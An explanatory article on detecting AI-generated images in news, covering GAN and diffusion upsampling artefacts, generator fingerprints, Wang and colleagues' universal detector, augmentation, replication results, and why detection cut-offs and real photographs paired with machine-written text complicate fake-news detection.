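# Detecting generated images in news, and why real photographs with machine-written text are harder

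## What is the claim, and which kinds of false news does it compare?

Generated images are pictures that a computer model makes from scratch, usually from a written description. They now appear alongside camera photographs in news stories and social media posts, and researchers build programs called image detectors to tell the two apart. Language models also write articles and captions that pass for a reporter's work. A false news story may combine machine-written text with either a generated image or a real photograph.

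Tan, Plummer and Saenko (2020), at Boston University, judged machine-written news much harder to detect when it is paired with a real photograph than with a generated one. For their paper, *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News*, they built a collection of machine-written articles for testing detection programs. They left out pictures from generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading kind of image generator, because they considered these "easy to detect even without exposure to them during training time". They kept the photographs that the New York Times had run with the original articles, and called this "the much harder setting".

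The words about exposure refer to how a detector is trained. Its builders show it, for example, pictures from one GAN mixed with real photographs, and training adjusts the program until it can tell them apart. The claim is that such a detector also catches pictures from GANs it wasn't trained on. The paper later states more broadly that "machine-generated images are relatively easy to detect". The difference mattered little in 2020, but it matters now because many current generators are not GANs.

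Tan and colleagues cite Sheng-Yu Wang and others (2019) as evidence, but in their reference list that year belongs to a paper on faces altered in Photoshop. The finding they describe fits the same group's 2020 paper on generated images, whose title ends with the words "for now". Tan and colleagues did not test the other half of the claim, that real photographs make detection harder. Every article in their collection kept its original photographs, so they never compared GAN-generated pictures with real ones. The inference is still reasonable, because when the picture has no signs of being generated, a detector can use only the words and how well they fit the photograph.

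Suppose a website publishes an article, written by a language model, reporting that a dam above a small town failed this week and flooded the main street. No dam failed. If the website illustrates the article with a generated picture of the flooded street, an image detector might catch it. If it instead uses a press photograph of the same street from 2019, when the river did flood, the detector will correctly score the photograph as unlikely to be generated, and the false story will go undetected.

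### The programs involved

*Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes how the two neural networks in a GAN train against each other. One network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The other, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real photographs and the generator's pictures and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training repeatedly adjusts the discriminator to make better estimates and the generator to produce pictures that receive higher estimates. The inventors of GANs compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. After training, the generator makes pictures without the discriminator.

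Generated images can be easy to detect even though the generator was trained to fool a detector, because it was trained against only one, and a different detector may pick up traces that the first missed. There is also a theoretical reason to expect such traces. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues, whose analysis Shirvani summarises, argued that real pictures and GAN pictures occupy almost separate regions in the space of all possible images, so a nearly perfect detector exists in principle.

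A diffusion model instead starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Combined with a text model, it can generate a picture from a written description, and many modern text-to-image systems work this way. Autoregressive generators build a picture piece by piece, generating each piece based on the earlier ones. Many language models write text the same way, by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. This procedure doesn't check the text against real events, so the same model can produce an accurate summary of a council meeting and an account of a dam failure that never happened.

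An image detector takes only an image as input and outputs a score for how likely it is that a model made it. Many detectors are neural networks. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) describe them as using artefacts that people cannot see, or other properties of how a generator works. They also name two open problems: detecting images that someone has altered since their creation, and detecting images from generators that are new to the detector, which is easy according to the 2020 claim.

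### How an item was made, and whether it is true

Discussions of fake news often confuse whether a person or a machine made an item with whether the item is true. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, object to judging truth by origin, since a machine-made text may be accurate and a human one false. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues make the same distinction for labels, separating those that describe how an item was made from those that warn that it may mislead.

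The program in Tan and colleagues' 2020 work classified articles by origin, human or machine, and not by truth. Their concern was disinformation, and the machine-written articles in their collection stood in for it. Outside such a collection, machine authorship is an unreliable sign of disinformation. Fortune (2024) reported that the Associated Press was experimenting with an AI tool that translates some of its stories from English into Spanish, with a note at the end explaining the technology's part. A perfect detector of machine-written text should flag those translations, but a reader who took the flag to mean "false" would be wrong.

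It is also not always clear whether an article counts as machine-written. Germani and Spitale imagine a newsroom that uses one program to transcribe interviews, another to summarise background documents and a third to suggest headlines, after which editors choose, rewrite and check. It is hard to say which of these steps a label on the finished article should describe. They grant that signals of machine origin help against large-scale automated activity, such as spam. Lead Stories' *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026) describes a network of over 750 Facebook pages that posted AI-generated stories for Belgian and Dutch audiences, including false reports that the Dutch king and the cyclist Eddy Merckx had died. The investigators counted almost a million posts in two years. For a platform facing that volume, knowing that a machine wrote the posts has some use even before anyone checks them.

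An edited photograph, in which someone has altered part of a genuine image, falls between a real picture and a generated one. In January 2026 the White House posted an altered photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney, that showed tears running down her face. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* reports that the Homeland Security Secretary had already posted the original, in which Levy Armstrong's expression is neutral. Fortune (2026) contrasted the realistic edit with the cartoonlike AI pictures that the administration had been sharing until then.

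Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) reports that in November Representative Ro Khanna posted a picture of himself and his father watching a football game. OpenAI's verification tool found a watermark in it, an invisible signal that the company's image tools leave in their output, which indicated that the picture had been made with those tools. Khanna explained that he had used AI to blur some family photographs, and he posted a version with those photographs blocked out instead. The tool found no watermark in that version. The first result correctly showed that OpenAI's software had been used, but it would have misled anyone who took it to mean that the scene was generated.

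Fact-checkers therefore tend to ask both questions. For example, a picture circulated in October 2026 of Benjamin Netanyahu in front of a whiteboard plan involving "SPAIN", and an online tool traced it to OpenAI's generators. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Netanyahu In Front Of Whiteboard Plan Involving "SPAIN"* (2026) also describes a separate search that found no matching report from an established news outlet.

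A genuine photograph can deceive without any alteration. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) sorts misleading images on the social network X into AI-generated, edited and miscaptioned, where "miscaptioned" means authentic media in a misleading context. Many papers call such pictures "out of context". The text may misstate the place, date, event or person. Several kinds of misleading image can follow the same event. RNZ (2026) reported that both AI deepfakes and recycled old images spread on social media after US forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026.

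In a case from Ireland, a real photograph showed the wrong person. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *The life, death and rebirth of an AI-generated news outlet*, the site BNN Breaking had used a chatbot to paraphrase another outlet's article. The result appeared on Microsoft's MSN under the headline "Prominent Irish broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct", with a photograph of the disc jockey Dave Fanning, who was not the broadcaster in question. The headline named nobody, but placing his photograph above it falsely implied that he was the one facing trial.

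The table classifies news items by their kind of picture and text, and by whether the whole item conveys something true. Several examples come from a survey in which Höltervennhoff and colleagues paired real and generated images with true and false claims. They could not find enough true claims with generated pictures on fact-checking sites, so they made more by rewriting the captions of false posts. The Paris example is one of these. The Associated Press entry assumes that a translated story keeps a press photograph.

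| Picture and text | The item conveys something true | The item conveys something false |
|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | Rubbish fills the streets of Paris during a collectors' strike, from Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Hurricane Milton has flooded Disneyland, from Höltervennhoff and colleagues |
| Edited photograph | Ro Khanna watches football with his father, from Lead Stories | Nekima Levy Armstrong weeps during her arrest, from CBS News |
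| Genuine photograph, human-written text | Cars pile up in Valencia after the rain of October 2024, from Höltervennhoff and colleagues | A photograph of a 2014 fire shows Sean Combs's mansion burning, from Höltervennhoff and colleagues |
| Genuine photograph, machine-written text | An Associated Press story in an AI tool's Spanish translation, from Fortune | Dave Fanning faces trial, from the Hawaii Tribune-Herald |

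Some items don't fit in a single column. One X user made a picture of American soldiers in fatigues escorting Maduro after his capture. The capture was real, but the picture misrepresented the scene. In *After Nicolás Maduro's capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral*, Tuquero (2026) points out that the agents escorting him in authentic images wore no fatigues.

The 2020 comparison concerns the top and bottom rows of the table. The bottom row is not quite the same as miscaptioning, because in the articles that Tan and colleagues thought most dangerous, the photograph kept its correct caption and only the article around it was machine-written. The dam story could be either kind. If the caption reads "Main Street under water on Tuesday", the 2019 photograph is miscaptioned. If the caption gives the true date and the article uses the picture only as background, every statement about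 the photograph is correct, but the dam failure is still invented. Comparing the photograph with its caption may catch the first version but not the second, because there the caption matches the photograph.

### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a newsroom runs an image detector on 1,000 pictures, 100 of them generated and 900 genuine. The detector scores each picture from 0 to 1, and the newsroom flags any picture that scores above 0.5. It flags 80 of the generated pictures and 45 of the genuine ones. The true positive rate is the share of generated pictures that are flagged, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine pictures that are flagged, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Even at that 5% rate, more than a third of the flagged pictures (45 of 125) are genuine, because the newsroom checked nine times as many genuine pictures as generated ones.

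Plain accuracy, the share of all 1,000 pictures that the detector gets right, is 93.5%. This makes the detector look better than it is, because a program that never flagged anything would score 90% on the same pictures. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on generated pictures (80%) and genuine ones (95%), which gives 87.5%. The program that flags nothing gets 50%, no better than guessing.

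Average precision measures how well a detector ranks generated pictures above genuine ones, regardless of the cut-off. Suppose a detector gives three generated pictures scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20, and three genuine ones scores of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Starting from the highest score, we calculate at each generated picture the share of pictures so far that are generated. The shares are 1 out of 1, 2 out of 2 and 3 out of 4, and their average is about 92%. Guessing would give roughly 50% on a large set with equal numbers of each kind. But no picture here scores above 0.5, so at the newsroom's cut-off this detector flags nothing and its balanced accuracy is 50%. A detector with high average precision therefore still needs a suitable cut-off, and the right cut-off for one generator may be wrong for another.

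What counts as a success also depends on what is being tested. In their survey of 1,354 people, Höltervennhoff and colleagues counted a "hit" when a participant rated a true claim as true, whatever had produced the picture. For an image detector, a hit is flagging a generated picture, and leaving a genuine photograph unflagged is also correct. The 2019 photograph of the flooded street is genuine, so a detector with a balanced accuracy of 100% would always pass it, even when it appears with the dam story.

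## Why do GAN-generated pictures carry traces that a program can find?

A GAN makes a large picture by enlarging a small grid of values several times. Each enlargement, called upsampling, must fill in values that the smaller grid doesn't contain, and the usual ways of doing this leave a faint pattern that repeats at regular intervals. People rarely notice the pattern, but a program can find it by measuring how much fine, repeating detail the picture contains.

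A generator that starts from a 4 by 4 grid needs eight doublings to reach 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Each grid in between holds many layers of numbers, which later stages of the network combine into colours. Each doubling leaves three quarters of the positions in the new grid empty, and the generator needs a rule for filling them. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Karaman and Chang, 2019) describes the two most common rules as versions of one procedure. The generator inserts zeros between the known values, then applies a small filter that replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. In transposed convolution, the network learns the weights during training, while in nearest-neighbour interpolation they are fixed so that each empty position receives a copy of an adjacent value.

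### What inserting zeros does to the spectrum

The frequency spectrum describes a picture as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are broad waves, which account for gradual changes such as a sky that darkens towards the top. High frequencies are fine waves, which account for edges and hair. For a single row of N pixels with brightness x(0), x(1) and so on, the discrete Fourier transform gives the strength of each wave:

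X(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N)

Here k is the number of times the wave repeats along the row, and the sum runs over all N pixels. For example, the four-pixel row [3, 1, 2, 4] has the transform [10, 1+3i, 0, 1−3i]. The first value is the sum of the pixels. The second has size √10, or about 3.16, and belongs to a wave that rises and falls once along the row. The last value mirrors the second and adds no information.

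Inserting zeros gives [3, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 4, 0], and the transform of these eight values is [10, 1+3i, 0, 1−3i, 10, 1+3i, 0, 1−3i], which contains the original transform twice. Zhang and colleagues prove that this always happens. The zeros add nothing to the sum, and the remaining pixels sit at every second position, where wave k and wave k+N have the same height, so both waves get the same strength.

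The second 10 belongs to the highest frequency that eight pixels can hold, a wave that switches between bright and dark at every pixel. A real photograph would almost never contain so much of it. Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, note that the power of natural images falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so a wave twice as fine has about a quarter of the power. Inserting zeros copies the strong low frequencies into the high frequencies, where photographs have very little power.

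The filter that follows has to remove these copies. Linear interpolation, for instance, fills each gap with the average of its two neighbours. If we treat the row as a loop, the result is [3, 2, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 3.5]. The table gives the strength of each frequency for this and other methods. Frequencies 5 to 7 mirror 3 to 1. The totals double after filtering because twice as many pixels are filled.

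| Method | Frequency 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros inserted, no filter | 10 | 3.16 | 0 | 3.16 | 10 |
| Nearest-neighbour interpolation | 20 | 5.84 | 0 | 2.42 | 0 |
| Linear interpolation | 20 | 5.40 | 0 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Perfect filter | 20 | 6.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds of interpolation remove the component at frequency 4 but leave a residue at frequency 3, where the original row had nothing. With linear interpolation the residue is 0.93, about a sixth of the true component of 5.40. Linear interpolation leaves less residue than nearest-neighbour interpolation, but it also weakens the true wave more. Heavier filtering therefore doesn't fully solve the problem for a GAN, because a picture that has lost too much fine detail looks blurred, which makes it easy to recognise, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

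With transposed convolution, the learned filter is not guaranteed to remove the copies. Zhang and colleagues found bright spots in the spectrum of a generated face, at a quarter and three quarters of the width and height, and attribute them to two consecutive upsampling steps. If the first step leaves a wave that alternates at every pixel, the second stretches it to repeat every four pixels, which is a frequency of one quarter, and adds a copy at three quarters. The residue forms a faint checkerboard in the picture.

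### What researchers measured in real GAN pictures

Zhang and colleagues tested their explanation by reproducing the upsampling pattern in real photographs. Their program, AutoGAN, shrinks a photograph to a small grid and enlarges it again with the same upsampling steps as a GAN. The reconstruction looks much like the original but carries the pattern. They then trained a detector to separate the spectra of real horse photographs from those of the reconstructions, and tested it on pictures from CycleGAN, which turns horses into zebras and summer scenes into winter ones. The detector averaged 94.0% accuracy over 14 kinds of image, although it had never been trained on a CycleGAN picture. A detector that used raw pixels instead of spectra averaged 65.3%.

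This is good evidence that upsampling causes a trace that detectors can use, but the result depended on the training photographs. When these showed apples instead of horses, average accuracy fell to 57.9%. The apple photographs had lost much of their fine detail to heavy compression. The filling-in rule also mattered. A detector trained on CycleGANs with transposed convolution scored 93.1% on pictures of that kind. It scored only 54.0%, close to guessing, on pictures from CycleGANs that the researchers had rebuilt with nearest-neighbour interpolation.

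Frank and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which is related to the Fourier transform and is also used in JPEG compression. They averaged the spectra of 10,000 faces from StyleGAN, a leading GAN at the time, and found a grid of bright points and unusually strong high frequencies. The average spectrum of 10,000 real faces had neither. A linear classifier, which only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, separated real from generated faces with 100% accuracy using the spectra and 75.78% using the pixels.

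They also retrained StyleGAN on photographs of bedrooms with three different upsampling filters. The linear classifier's accuracy on the spectra was 98.24% with nearest-neighbour, 85.96% with bilinear (linear interpolation in two directions) and 84.20% with a wider smoothing filter. The trace became weaker as the filters became smoother, as the worked example would suggest, but enough of it remained for a small neural network to reach 100% accuracy on all three versions.

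In *Watch your Up-Convolution*, Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020) reduced the spectrum of a picture to a single curve by adding up the power at each frequency, whatever the direction of the waves. To isolate the effect of upsampling, they shrank real pictures to half their size and trained a simple network to restore them. The restored pictures had too much energy at high frequencies when the network enlarged them with transposed convolution, and too little when it used interpolation. A simple classifier that used only the curve identified high-resolution generated faces with 100% accuracy. It reached 85% on single frames from videos with altered faces, where the face typically measured only about 80 by 80 pixels.

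### Fingerprints of individual generators

Some researchers looked for marks that identify which generator made a picture. They took the idea from cameras. Small manufacturing flaws in a camera's sensor leave the same faint pattern in all its photographs, which investigators use to link a photograph to a camera.

In *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (2018), Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues applied the same method to GANs. They estimated each picture's content with a denoising filter and subtracted it, leaving a residual R. They assumed that R = F + W, where F is the fingerprint, a pattern common to all pictures from one source, and W is noise that differs from picture to picture. Averaging many residuals keeps F and cancels most of W. If the noise is independent, averaging 512 residuals shrinks it by a factor of about 23. The averages showed stable, nearly periodic patterns that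 differed for each GAN. The researchers then matched new pictures from 20 GANs and two cameras to the closest fingerprint and identified the source correctly about 90% of the time.

Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, trained a neural network to identify which of four GANs had made a picture of a face, or whether the picture was real. It was right 99.43% of the time. They then trained ten copies of one GAN, ProGAN, with the same design and the same photographs, changing only the random numbers from which training started. The network still identified the right copy, or recognised a real photograph, in 99.14% of cases. Changing one of the 100,000 training images also produced a distinct fingerprint.

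Upsampling therefore can't fully explain a fingerprint, because the ten copies had identical upsampling steps. The weights each copy learned must also contribute. A mark peculiar to one copy doesn't help a program recognise another, so a detector that works on unfamiliar GANs, as claimed in 2020, must rely on traces they share. Marra and colleagues found only weak similarity between the fingerprints of GANs with the same design.

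Fingerprints are also easy to damage. When Yu and colleagues added random noise or JPEG compression to the faces, their network's accuracy at picking the right source out of 11 fell to about 9%, no better than guessing. Further training on pictures with the same kind of damage raised it to 93% for noise and 88% for compression. *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (2026) adds that fingerprinting methods often assume access to a generator's internals or training data. Yu and colleagues' network needs only sample pictures labelled by source, but someone checking a news picture may not know which generators to sample.

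### Is the trace inherent or a design choice?

Frank and colleagues considered the flaw structural because every GAN has to turn a small set of numbers into a large picture, so they argued that their method would remain usable. They had tried to train GANs to produce natural spectra, but their changes either had no effect or made training collapse.

Durall and colleagues reported more success. During training, they penalized the generator when the energy curve of its images departed from that of real photographs. A single 3 by 3 filter, the usual size, was too small to correct the error, so they also added three layers of 5 by 5 filters after the last upsampling step. With both changes, the curves of generated and real faces nearly matched.

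Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, then showed that a GAN can avoid the excess at high frequencies without any penalty. Because a small grid can't hold the finest waves of a large picture, they reasoned that the early stages of a generator were unlikely to be directly responsible for the excess, and changed only the last upsampling step. They trained three GANs on celebrity faces at 128 by 128 pixels and compared three methods for that step: inserting zeros, nearest-neighbour interpolation and bilinear interpolation, each with several sizes and numbers of filters.

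Every version that inserted zeros had the wrong amount of energy at high frequencies. Of the 24 versions that used interpolation, 22 avoided the problem, and their scores on a standard measure of image quality stayed about the same. The researchers also tested a detector by Tarik Dzanic and colleagues, which uses three numbers to describe how the energy falls off at the highest frequencies. After training on pictures from the original GANs, the detector caught between 68% and almost 100% of the pictures from versions that inserted zeros, but less than 0.5% of those from versions that used interpolation.

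The experiment also makes it less clear why Durall and colleagues' correction worked. Chandrasegaran and colleagues noticed that its published code combined the penalty with nearest-neighbour interpolation in the last step. In their own tests, changing the upsampling without adding the penalty was enough for two of the three GANs.

The excess energy at the highest frequencies therefore comes from a design choice. Chandrasegaran and colleagues don't claim that their change always works. In StarGAN, which edits existing faces, bilinear interpolation removed the discrepancy but nearest-neighbour interpolation did not. Their result also doesn't show that a GAN can avoid every trace, because they averaged the spectra over all directions, and such an average can look normal even if a few isolated peaks remain. Frank and colleagues' StyleGANs already used interpolation, and a neural network could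 still recognise all their pictures.

Researchers disagree about what causes the discrepancies. *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (Ricker, Damm and colleagues, 2022) lists two explanations besides upsampling. One is that the filters in these networks are poorly suited to learning high frequencies, and the other is that the discriminator doesn't give the generator accurate enough feedback about them. If either is right, better upsampling alone would not make a GAN's spectrum natural.

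### Which traces diffusion models share

Diffusion models have no discriminator, and the early ones removed noise directly from the pixels of a full-size image. Ricker and colleagues compared five GANs with five diffusion models trained on the same collection of bedroom photographs. They report that the diffusion pictures lacked the grid typical of GANs, and suggest this is one reason detectors built for GANs did worse on them. The diffusion pictures instead had too little energy at high frequencies. Ricker and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which favours a convincing appearance over exact fine detail.

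Many later diffusion models end with an enlarging step. Shirvani describes how the field moved from working on pixels to a smaller "latent" grid, which is more efficient. A separate network, the decoder, then enlarges the finished grid into a picture. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) examined three such models in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*. Two had decoders that enlarge the grid by a factor of 4, and their pictures had spectral peaks at multiples of 1/4. The third enlarged it by a factor of 8, and its peaks were at multiples of 1/8. The upsampling explanation predicts this link between the enlargement factor and the spacing of the peaks.

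Corvi and colleagues found artefacts in images from every generator they tested, both GANs and diffusion models, although some newer ones had much weaker peaks. Some of the patterns came from the training data rather than the generator's design. Diffusion models trained on JPEG files reproduced the 8 by 8 grid that JPEG compression leaves in real photographs. A detector that treats any regular grid as a sign of generation could therefore flag compressed photographs or pass generated pictures that resemble them.

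These measurements used pictures taken directly from the generator. Social networks usually compress and resize uploads, and Corvi and colleagues found that strong JPEG compression completely hid the traces of Stable Diffusion, a widely used latent diffusion model. Zhang and colleagues had seen the same problem with GANs, where compressing the generated pictures cut their detector's accuracy from 92.9% to 48.1%. Training on compressed pictures raised it to 89.3%.

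### Looking at neighbouring pixels

Because the spectral pattern varies between generators, some later detectors use small groups of pixels instead. In *Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2023), Tan, Liu and colleagues divide a picture into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. In each block they subtract the value of one pixel from the other three, and they train a detector on these differences alone.

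The earlier example shows why the differences are informative. Nearest-neighbour interpolation turns [3, 1, 2, 4] into [3, 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4], so the difference within each pair is always zero. With linear interpolation, the second value in each pair is always halfway between the values on either side of it. Brightness in a photograph doesn't follow such rules. In a real generator, further filters change the values after upsampling, but they apply the same weights everywhere. Tan, Liu and colleagues argue that some of the relationship between neighbouring values therefore survives.

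They trained the detector only on real photographs and ProGAN pictures of cars, cats, chairs and horses, then tested it on 28 generators. Eleven were diffusion models, and they report that the detector worked on many of these too. That fits the mechanism, since most diffusion models also contain upsampling layers, either in the decoder or in the network that removes the noise. Resizing should also weaken this signal, because it mixes pixels from adjacent blocks.

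## How well did a detector trained on one GAN recognise others?

The main evidence that a detector can recognise images from unfamiliar GANs comes from *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, by Sheng-Yu Wang, Oliver Wang and colleagues (2019). They asked whether one "universal" detector could recognise pictures from any generator built as a convolutional neural network (CNN), a network that processes images with small filters. They trained the detector on images from a single GAN. It ranked pictures from most other GANs as more likely to be generated than real photographs, with few errors, but it was much less accurate when it had to label each picture as real or generated.

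### Training on ProGAN, testing on other generators

Wang and colleagues took ResNet-50, a standard network already trained to name objects in photographs, and trained it further on 720,000 images. Half came from 20 copies of ProGAN, each trained on photographs of one kind of object, such as cats or horses. Each copy generated 18,000 images, and the researchers added 18,000 photographs of the same kind of object so that the detector couldn't identify generated images by what they showed.

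The detector was tested on 11 generators. One was ProGAN, which it was trained on, and five were GANs it had not met in training: StyleGAN, BigGAN, CycleGAN, StarGAN and GauGAN. The other five were not GANs. Two built scenes from a plan of what should appear where, one brightened photographs taken in the dark, one enlarged small photographs (super-resolution) and one swapped faces in videos. The evidence about unfamiliar GANs therefore comes from the five listed above, plus StyleGAN2, which came out at about the same time as the paper.

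The researchers also trained versions of the detector on images damaged at random by blurring, JPEG compression, or both, a practice called augmentation. The table gives each version's average precision in per cent. The percentages in the first column are the chance that an image received each kind of damage.

| Damage during training | StyleGAN | BigGAN | CycleGAN | StarGAN | GauGAN | Average of the five GANs | Super-resolution | Face swaps |
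|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 72.2 | 84.0 | 100.0 | 67.0 | 83.9 | 93.6 | 98.2 |
| Blur (50%) | 99.0 | 82.5 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 74.7 | 89.3 | 53.7 | 95.1 |
| JPEG (50%) | 99.0 | 87.8 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 97.5 | 93.9 | 78.1 | 88.1 |
| Blur and JPEG (50% each) | 98.5 | 88.2 | 96.8 | 95.4 | 98.1 | 95.4 | 63.9 | 66.3 |
| Blur and JPEG (10% each) | 99.6 | 84.5 | 93.5 | 98.2 | 89.5 | 93.1 | 70.5 | 89.0 |

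On the five GANs, augmentation raised the average from 83.9% to 95.4%. BigGAN rose from 72.2% to 88.2% and GauGAN from 67.0% to 98.1%. The version with lighter damage did best on StyleGAN, at 99.6%, and reached 99.1% on StyleGAN2. Over all 11 generators, the average rose only from 90.1% to 90.8% with the heavier combination, because the detector lost about 30 points each on super-resolution and face swaps.

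Variety in the training images helped too. A detector trained on two kinds of object averaged 81.3% over the 11 generators, compared with 91.4% for 16 kinds and 90.8% for all 20. The smaller training sets also held fewer images, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Andrew Owens, who co-wrote the paper, later studied variety among generators. *Community Forensics* (Park and Owens, 2024) calls limited diversity in training data a major obstacle to recognising unfamiliar generators, and uses images collected from 4,803 models to address it.

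### Why damaging the training images helped

The idea of blurring came from Xuan, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization of GAN Image Forensics*. They reasoned that a detector tends to learn fine, noise-like details specific to the GAN it trains on. Blurring both real and generated images destroys those details, so the detector has to find other differences, which are more likely to appear in pictures from other GANs. Their own gains were small. A detector trained on ProGAN faces caught 26.0% of the faces from an older GAN, and 35.0% after training with blur.

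The same reasoning explains the loss on super-resolution. A super-resolution program starts from a real photograph and adds only fine detail, so only that detail can reveal its use. A detector trained on blurred images learns to rely less on fine detail. Using blur alone in training cut average precision on these pictures to 53.7%, close to guessing. Wang and colleagues did not explain the loss on face swaps. Blur alone did little harm there, but the heavier combination lowered average precision by 32 points.

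JPEG compression may have helped partly by reducing a fault in the training set. *Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World* (Cavia, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) points out that in training sets of this kind, the photographs are JPEG files, while the generated pictures are in a lossless format. A detector can therefore score well in training by recognising compression. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) argues that compressing images at random improves detectors partly because it narrows this difference, although it doesn't remove it.

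### Repeating the experiment

Frank and Holz, who also worked on the 2020 study of StyleGAN's spectrum, rebuilt the detector from scratch. Their 2021 paper, *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, confirmed both main findings, that augmentation usually helps and that more varied training data helps. With the heavier combination of blur and JPEG, their detector averaged 93.8% over the 11 generators, against 90.8% for the original.

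Frank and Holz then discovered that they had misread the recipe. Wang and colleagues decided separately whether to blur an image and whether to compress it, while Frank and Holz had applied both to the same half of the images. Correcting this lowered the average to 91.4% and the score on face swaps from 93.7% to 73.0%. Even with the correct recipe, three training runs scored between 72.6% and 78.3% on super-resolution and between 84.8% and 90.7% on brightened photographs, so small differences between versions of the detector mean little for these generators. Frank and Holz contacted Wang about the discrepancies, and the original team agreed that it was hard to say exactly why augmentation helps.

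Changing the GAN used for training made a larger difference. Frank and Holz trained one detector on ProGAN pictures of cats and horses and another on StyleGAN2 pictures of the same animals, both with the heavier augmentation. Average precision over 12 generators was 87.6% for the first and 74.2% for the second. On CycleGAN pictures, the scores were 89.1% and 57.0%. ProGAN was an older design, and Frank and Holz suggest that its pictures had more in common with those of the mostly older generators in the test. If this is right, part of the original success came from the choice of ProGAN. They warn that users may have to keep adding pictures from new generators to the training data.

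### From a good ranking to a usable cut-off

Accuracy, unlike average precision, depends on a cut-off, and the accuracy figures in Wang and colleagues' appendix were much lower than their average precision figures. The table shows both measures for the detector with the heavier augmentation, as Cavia and colleagues list them. The last column, from a separate test in *Are GAN Generated Images Easy to Detect?* (Gragnaniello, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2021), shows the share of generated pictures that Wang and colleagues' detector caught when the cut-off allowed a false positive rate of 5%.

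| Generator | Average precision | Accuracy | Caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 98.5% | 73.4% | 73.9% |
| StyleGAN2 | 98.0% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
| BigGAN | 88.2% | 59.0% | 45.2% |
| CycleGAN | 96.8% | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| StarGAN | 95.4% | 80.9% | 89.4% |
| GauGAN | 98.1% | 79.3% | 86.3% |
| Face swaps | 66.3% | 51.1% | not tested |

*Towards Universal GAN Image Detection* (Cozzolino, Gragnaniello and colleagues, 2021) explains the gap by plotting the detector's scores. Scores for pictures from different GANs fall in different ranges, so each GAN needs its own cut-off. Wang and colleagues had observed that one real and one generated picture are enough to estimate a good cut-off for a new generator. That helps only if the checker knows which generator to sample, and with a news picture they usually don't.

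Another detector, PatchForensics, had the most extreme results. On large StyleGAN2 faces, it had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.912 but an accuracy of 50.0% at a cut-off of 0.5. The AUC is the probability that a random generated picture scores higher than a random genuine one.

Cozzolino and colleagues also tested detectors with the cut-off set to flag only 1% of genuine photographs. At that setting, Wang and colleagues' detector caught 58.5% of generated pictures on average, and 16.2% of those from BigGAN. If a platform received a million pictures, 10,000 of them generated, the detector would catch 5,850 of the generated ones at the average rate and wrongly flag 9,900 genuine photographs.

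Sabel and Johansson (2021), in *On the Robustness and Generalizability of Face Synthesis Detection Methods*, also raise the concern that the original test took some of its real photographs from the same sources as the training set, so a detector might do well because it was trained on similar real photographs. This overlap seems to have had little effect on accuracy. Cozzolino and colleagues avoided it and measured 75.9% on StyleGAN and 59.2% on BigGAN, close to the figures above, although their test pictures also differed in other ways.

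The ranking was the more relevant result for Tan and colleagues' decision in 2020 to leave GAN pictures out of their collection, because researchers who build a test set know which GAN they used and could choose the cut-off to suit it. The evidence gave much weaker support for running the detector on pictures of unknown origin.

### The limits that the researchers named

Wang and colleagues pointed out that a forger needs only one convincing picture. Someone who can generate many may choose one that the detector fails to flag. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught 73.9% of StyleGAN pictures, so a forger who made ten could expect two or three to get through.

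They also expected most harmful pictures to circulate on social media, where platforms compress and resize them. Their detector tolerated some compression and blur because they had trained it on both, but they thought more work was needed.

The detector performed no better than chance on photographs that people had altered with Photoshop. These photographs don't come from a generator, so they can mislead readers without containing the upsampling patterns that this kind of detector relies on.

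### Harder tests in 2020 and 2021

Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020), in *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, tested two detectors, Xception and ForensicTransfer, on faces. They did not include Wang and colleagues' detector, which had not yet appeared. After training on StyleGAN faces, both detectors caught at least 98% of new StyleGAN faces. On ProGAN faces, ForensicTransfer caught 88.9% but Xception only 1.0%. Neither caught more than 0.3% of faces from GLOW, a generator that is not a GAN.

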